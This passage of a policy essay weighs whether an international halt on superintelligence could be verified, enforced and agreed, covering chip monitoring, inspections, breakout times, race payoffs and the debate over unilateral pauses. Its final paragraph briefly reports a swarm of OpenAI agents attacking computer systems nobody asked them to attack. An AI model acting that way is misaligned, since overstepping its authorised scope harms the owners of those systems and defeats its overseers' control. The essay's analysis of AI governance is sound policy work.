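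In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged their design technically sufficient "if implemented today". It would leave inference unrestricted only while models could not substantially automate AI research. As of December 2026, models are close to that ability and may already have it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

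Epoch AI's *Our latest work* offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a November test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Researchers evidently rely heavily on AI agents but cannot yet hand whole jobs to them. But MIRI's condition concerns substantial automation, which does not require AI to replace researchers entirely. Governments that signed a treaty in 2027 should probably plan to control the use of the strongest models from the first day.

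Controlling models that have already been trained would be much harder than controlling training. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, so a government that deleted a model could not prove it had deleted every copy.

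Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that the best open models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the gap is similar for AI research, anyone will be able to download something close to today's best research assistant by the middle of 2027. *The Closing Window* classifies the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later agree to them.

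### Will governments keep enforcing it?

A halt also depends on governments still wanting it years after signing. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and strong enough to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. China is unlikely to allow such a regulator. Its regulators answer to the Communist Party and the central government, and face pressure from local governments and industry. They tend to enforce AI rules in bursts that follow political priorities.

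In China, local officials would do much of the daily enforcement, and Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province with a successful AI company might protect it in the same way, and the company's own checks might be weak. Internal overseers at the retailer Pinduoduo were too weak to stop it from releasing apps that exploited security flaws to collect users' data.

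The pollution case suggests that Beijing can control local officials when it cares enough, so the more serious risk is that Beijing loses interest. China has a strong reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips and markets, but that reason will weaken as it makes more of its own chips. This will take time, since Huawei shipped the equivalent of only 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total that Voronoi's *Ranked* gives for the main suppliers, and Chan described Chinese chips as slower and harder to obtain. Still, a 20-year halt could easily outlast China's dependence. The United States already designs its own chips, so it has even less to lose by leaving.

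China's civil nuclear industry offers a more realistic model than independent regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese facilities alongside two national bodies, both within Party-led ministries. The system relies on technical competence and outside checks. For AI, central inspectors could bypass local officials. An international body could offer those officials training and equipment, which would also let it see what they were doing. Party committees inside companies could help enforce the rules if Beijing wanted them to.

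Other members could give China continuing reasons to comply, such as access to markets and monitored chips, senior roles in joint projects like GUARD, and a share of the profits from safe AI. They could also threaten sanctions. The nuclear comparison is limited, however, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil facilities to offer for inspection. A halt on ASI could not work if each government chose which data centres to open.

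### What inspectors can establish

Neither side could rely on the other's regulators, so each would need its own evidence. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, inspectors can already check, or soon will be able to, how many chips a facility has, where they are and how its operators divide them between training and running models. Inspectors cannot reliably determine what is happening inside a model.

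Technicians could fit existing chips with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on their data links. These would show how heavily the chips were used and how they communicated, but not what they were computing. Chips that could prove what they had computed would take a few years to develop and install widely. Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever trust such chips. The Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

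AI Frontiers argues that governments need not wait for any of this, because the United States and China could place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors would read internal messages, code and records of experiments, question employees and walk through the data centres. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI Frontiers says such inspections could support "many years of delay" while engineers built better tools. Companies would lose trade secrets, but it argues that foreign spies can already steal most of them.

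This is convincing for companies that both governments know about, but much less so for hidden projects. To find those, AI Frontiers relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which are good at exposing large data centres but not small ones. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. A government may also refuse to open its military sites, even if they contain no forbidden chips. If trust in the monitoring broke down, governments could switch off their chips and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the use of existing AI as well.

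### How quickly could a country break out?

Even perfect inspections help only if other governments have time to respond. MIRI's draft lets monitored chips keep running, so a country that openly abandoned the halt could start training almost at once. Chinese companies held the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to the chip newsletter *Weekly*. Working together at full efficiency, those chips could perform 10^27 operations in about ten days. The five largest American chip owners could do the same in little more than a day.

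A real attempt would take longer, probably months, because engineers would have to connect the chips, prepare data and deal with failures. ASI might also need far more than 10^27 FLOP. But the country could start from an existing frontier model, which would save time.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI prefers to keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and is optimistic that verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states. It is harder to be optimistic about the United States and China, which own most of the chips and could each retaliate against an attack. A compromise would be to limit production of new chips and let the old ones wear out, which would gradually lengthen the warning time.

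A compute cap with no limits on research would probably hold back today's most advanced capabilities for two to six years. With research limits and controls on the strongest models, a halt could plausibly last about ten years. This assumes that the United States and China sign before models that can automate AI research become freely available, that efficiency no more than doubles each year, that inspectors find nearly all large clusters, and that neither country leaves. There is little evidence that a halt could last 20 years or more. A halt that long would need much tighter control of research and probably a shrinking stock of chips, and it could still fail early if someone found a method that needed very little compute, as Sutton hopes to do.

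## Would the United States, China and others agree to a halt?

Whether a government would sign depends on how dangerous it thinks ASI is and on what it expects its rivals to do. To illustrate how these beliefs interact, suppose two countries can each race to build ASI or halt. As illustrative values, winning the race is worth 100 to a country and losing it is worth −50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 25 on average if there is no catastrophe. If both halt, each gets 0. If either country builds ASI, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which leaves both with −1,000 instead.

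If its rival halts, a country that races alone has an expected payoff of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This is positive only when p is below about 9%, so above that neither country gains by breaking a mutual halt. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that halts while its rival races faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning.

When p is between about 2.4% and 9%, both countries would do better halting together than racing together, but each would gain by cheating. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 2.4%, both would prefer to race.

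The situation above 9% resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will turn up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that a race to ASI may well be a stag hunt, which is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, and that governments may cause their rivals to defect by assuming that they will. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes in a personal capacity.

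How sure of its rival would a government have to be? On the numbers above, halting becomes the better choice at these levels of confidence:

| Probability of catastrophe | Confidence needed that the rival will halt |
|---|---|
| 5% | None is enough, because racing always pays |
| 10% | 87% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% |

A government that thinks ASI is very dangerous can accept imperfect inspections, while one that puts the risk at 10% would need to be nearly certain that its rival is complying. A government that puts the risk at 5% will race whatever inspections show, and its rival should then race too, however frightened it is. A lasting halt requires both governments to believe in the danger and to have good evidence that the other is complying.

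The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each country's ASI had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 36%. Racing against a rival would then be worth −344 and staying out −240, so halting would be better whatever the rival did. Carlsmith also allows for this possibility. This calculation probably overstates the case for halting, because American and Chinese companies use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes, and the loser of a race might never finish its system.

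### What a pause by one country would buy

MIRI wants all countries to join the agreement because any that stayed out could continue developing AI. In 2025 it estimated that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months.

The gap between the United States and China still seems to be about that long. The best open models are Chinese, so the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found in hacking is a rough guide to how far behind China is. It is only rough because companies in both countries also have models whose weights they keep private. An American pause might gain somewhat more time than that, because Chinese companies would lose the stronger models they now learn from and have far fewer chips. But nobody has shown that these disadvantages would turn a six-month lead into one of several years.

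The AI Futures Project thinks it would take several years to make the risk very small, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the American lead is nowhere near that long. He still wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This conditional pause by one country would use up part of a six-month lead in the hope of raising China's confidence. On the figures above, that is a reasonable trade for a government that puts the risk at 20%, but a poor one at 5%.

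People often answer proposals for a mutual pause with objections to a unilateral one. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, imagines such an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead, even though the supporter repeatedly explains that China would be pausing too. The supporter concedes that there are better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and then cheat.

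### Could one company go first?

In autumn 2026, Alexander started an argument about unilateral pauses with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that companies and countries worried about ASI should stop developing it even if their rivals continue, and that worried employees should resign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the case against SURA. A global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on careful companies being ahead when efforts to secure a pause fail. If those companies stop, or their most safety-minded staff leave, less careful companies will lead.

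*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. Alexander compares a unilateral stop to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Pace thinks a better comparison is a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one.

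That disagreement depends on whether a careful company's ASI would be much safer than a careless one's. If not, humanity gains little from the careful company being first. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback amounts in practice to the nationalist case for racing, since both depend on the good side building ASI first.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability research too, and moves the staff to alignment and products. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and invites others to help adapt it. It resumes training if nobody follows.

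A company that stopped like this would lose a limited part of its lead, and that sacrifice would make the stop better evidence of fear than an open letter. Irving also denies that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others did, because such a promise would oblige them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. This is a good point, but it also applies to his own plan. The company would have to decide when its pause had failed, and a rival could keep it waiting by showing vague interest. Announcing an end date at the start would reduce this problem.

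Events at Anthropic offer a small test of whether rivals follow one company's lead. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow down, and committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Later in September, the White House and six AI companies reached an accord that advocated similar steps.

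But letting in evaluators demands much less of a company than stopping does, and Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting. He has since committed Anthropic to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a more capable new model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. So rivals will welcome a modest step, at least in public, but whether they would follow a complete stop is unknown because no leading company has tried one.

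Even if a company's pause succeeded, it would not include China. At best, it would draw in other American companies and then the American government. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so the companies could not coordinate much on their own.

### How much support does a halt have?

ControlAI has tried to measure and build support among legislators. Under its *Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners draft laws against ASI and the work that leads to it, then ask lawmakers, officials and journalists to take a position on them. Countries would pass these laws first and then press for a treaty. In a British pilot, ControlAI won the support of more than 20 parliamentarians in under three months, over a third of those it briefed.

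By August 2026 the campaign had more than 125 supporters among British lawmakers and more than 30 among Canadian ones, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. The British supporters make up about 9% of the roughly 1,400 members of Parliament's two houses, which is a lot for a subject few politicians had heard of in 2024. However, ControlAI describes its early British supporters as recognising the risk of extinction and backing binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and a legislator could do both and still vote against a halt.

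Polls are ambiguous in the same way. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Someone who thinks so might want a ban, safety tests or just for chatbots to arrive at work more slowly, and we can't tell from the answer what they would give up to get it.

The British government wants an international agreement on AI that stops short of a halt. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A government could sign the compact and continue training larger models. The compact could still help a halt later, since disclosure and independent checks would give governments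 some of the evidence about each other that they now lack.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and none is a permanent ban like the one Senator Sanders has announced. A formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

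President Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. The September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Its title is also misleading, because "super intelligence" here need not mean AI that surpasses humans. The White House said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for artificial intelligence (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

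At their Washington summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their views of the danger seem to differ. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control.

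Xi's remark fits what the two-country example predicts once one side is ahead, though it is not an offer to stop. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning, a race is worth 55 to the United States and −5 to China, before counting the risk of catastrophe. China would then prefer a mutual halt even if ASI were perfectly safe, but the United States would prefer one only if p were above about 5%. The United States may therefore be harder to persuade than China, contrary to the common objection that China would never agree. China might still cheat, and it might resent an agreement that froze an American lead, so its government would have to say much more than Xi has said before anyone could count on its cooperation.

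Britain and Canada have even less chance of winning the race, so they would lose little from a halt unless they expect to share in an American victory. Their legislators' support is therefore weak evidence of what Washington would do. Evidence from December 2026 indicates that many governments will endorse human control and some will consider regulation, but neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt. Better inspections will not lead to a halt as long as an American president thinks the danger is negligible.

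### What would governments give up?

The most obvious drawback of a halt is losing the good that more advanced AI could do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a ten-year halt would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. MIRI's draft would reduce the loss by letting people keep existing models and build narrow medical systems, but nobody knows how many of the cures would need more general AI.

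*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are the benefits of AI, the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a unilateral pause but much weaker against a halt that China has joined and others can verify. Amodei also has a large financial interest in whether a pause happens. Karpf points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Governments have a similar interest, because they would lose tax revenue and economic growth. The US government would also be asking some of the country's most valuable companies to give up the growth their investors expect.

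Others fear that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, and that investors would leave during a pause, making it difficult to restart. It adds that if nobody ever builds ASI, everyone now alive will die anyway. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) finds the fear of a permanent pause hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget about advanced AI forever if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

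Grace's argument is stronger, though investment might take years to recover after a halt. Governments are more likely to end a halt too early than to keep it forever, because the incentives that make it hard to maintain would also push them to end it, and MIRI's draft lets any member withdraw.

The objection that a halt would concentrate power is harder to answer. thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whoever controlled the world's computing would have so much power that they might create a permanent authoritarian society. Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power, especially if the international body that stopped dangerous work also ran safety research and decided when development could resume. Countries might have to share algorithms they would rather keep secret to evaluate new models together.

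MIRI's draft partly addresses this concern. It leaves home computers alone, and it gives the United States and China vetoes that would stop either country from using the inspectorate to rule the other. But the vetoes would not protect citizens from their own government, or smaller countries from the two founders. Officials would question researchers from the first day, and might have to watch many more people as small clusters became dangerous.

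A race also concentrates power, probably more than a halt would. A government with the only obedient superintelligence would be even more powerful than one with a monopoly on inspecting chips. The risk of authoritarianism is therefore more a reason to limit the enforcers' powers and keep the halt short than a reason to prefer racing. Someone who expects many companies to develop ASI at about the same time, with none dominant, could reasonably disagree.

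Despite these drawbacks, Carlsmith wants governments to prepare to restrain AI, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks even a limited or temporary slowdown could help a lot. He calls more thorough success "a live possibility", but says the drawbacks of the restraints available in practice could outweigh their benefits, even if a serious risk from misaligned AI remained. He also rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for a halt. That last view suits his employer, but he is much more sympathetic to international restraint than Amodei is.

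He expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Amodei has already changed his mind. In 2023 he thought that pausing or slowing AI made little sense. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack injured no one and did little economic damage. A worse incident might persuade governments to agree to a halt, but by then anyone might be able to download a model that can automate AI research. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning.
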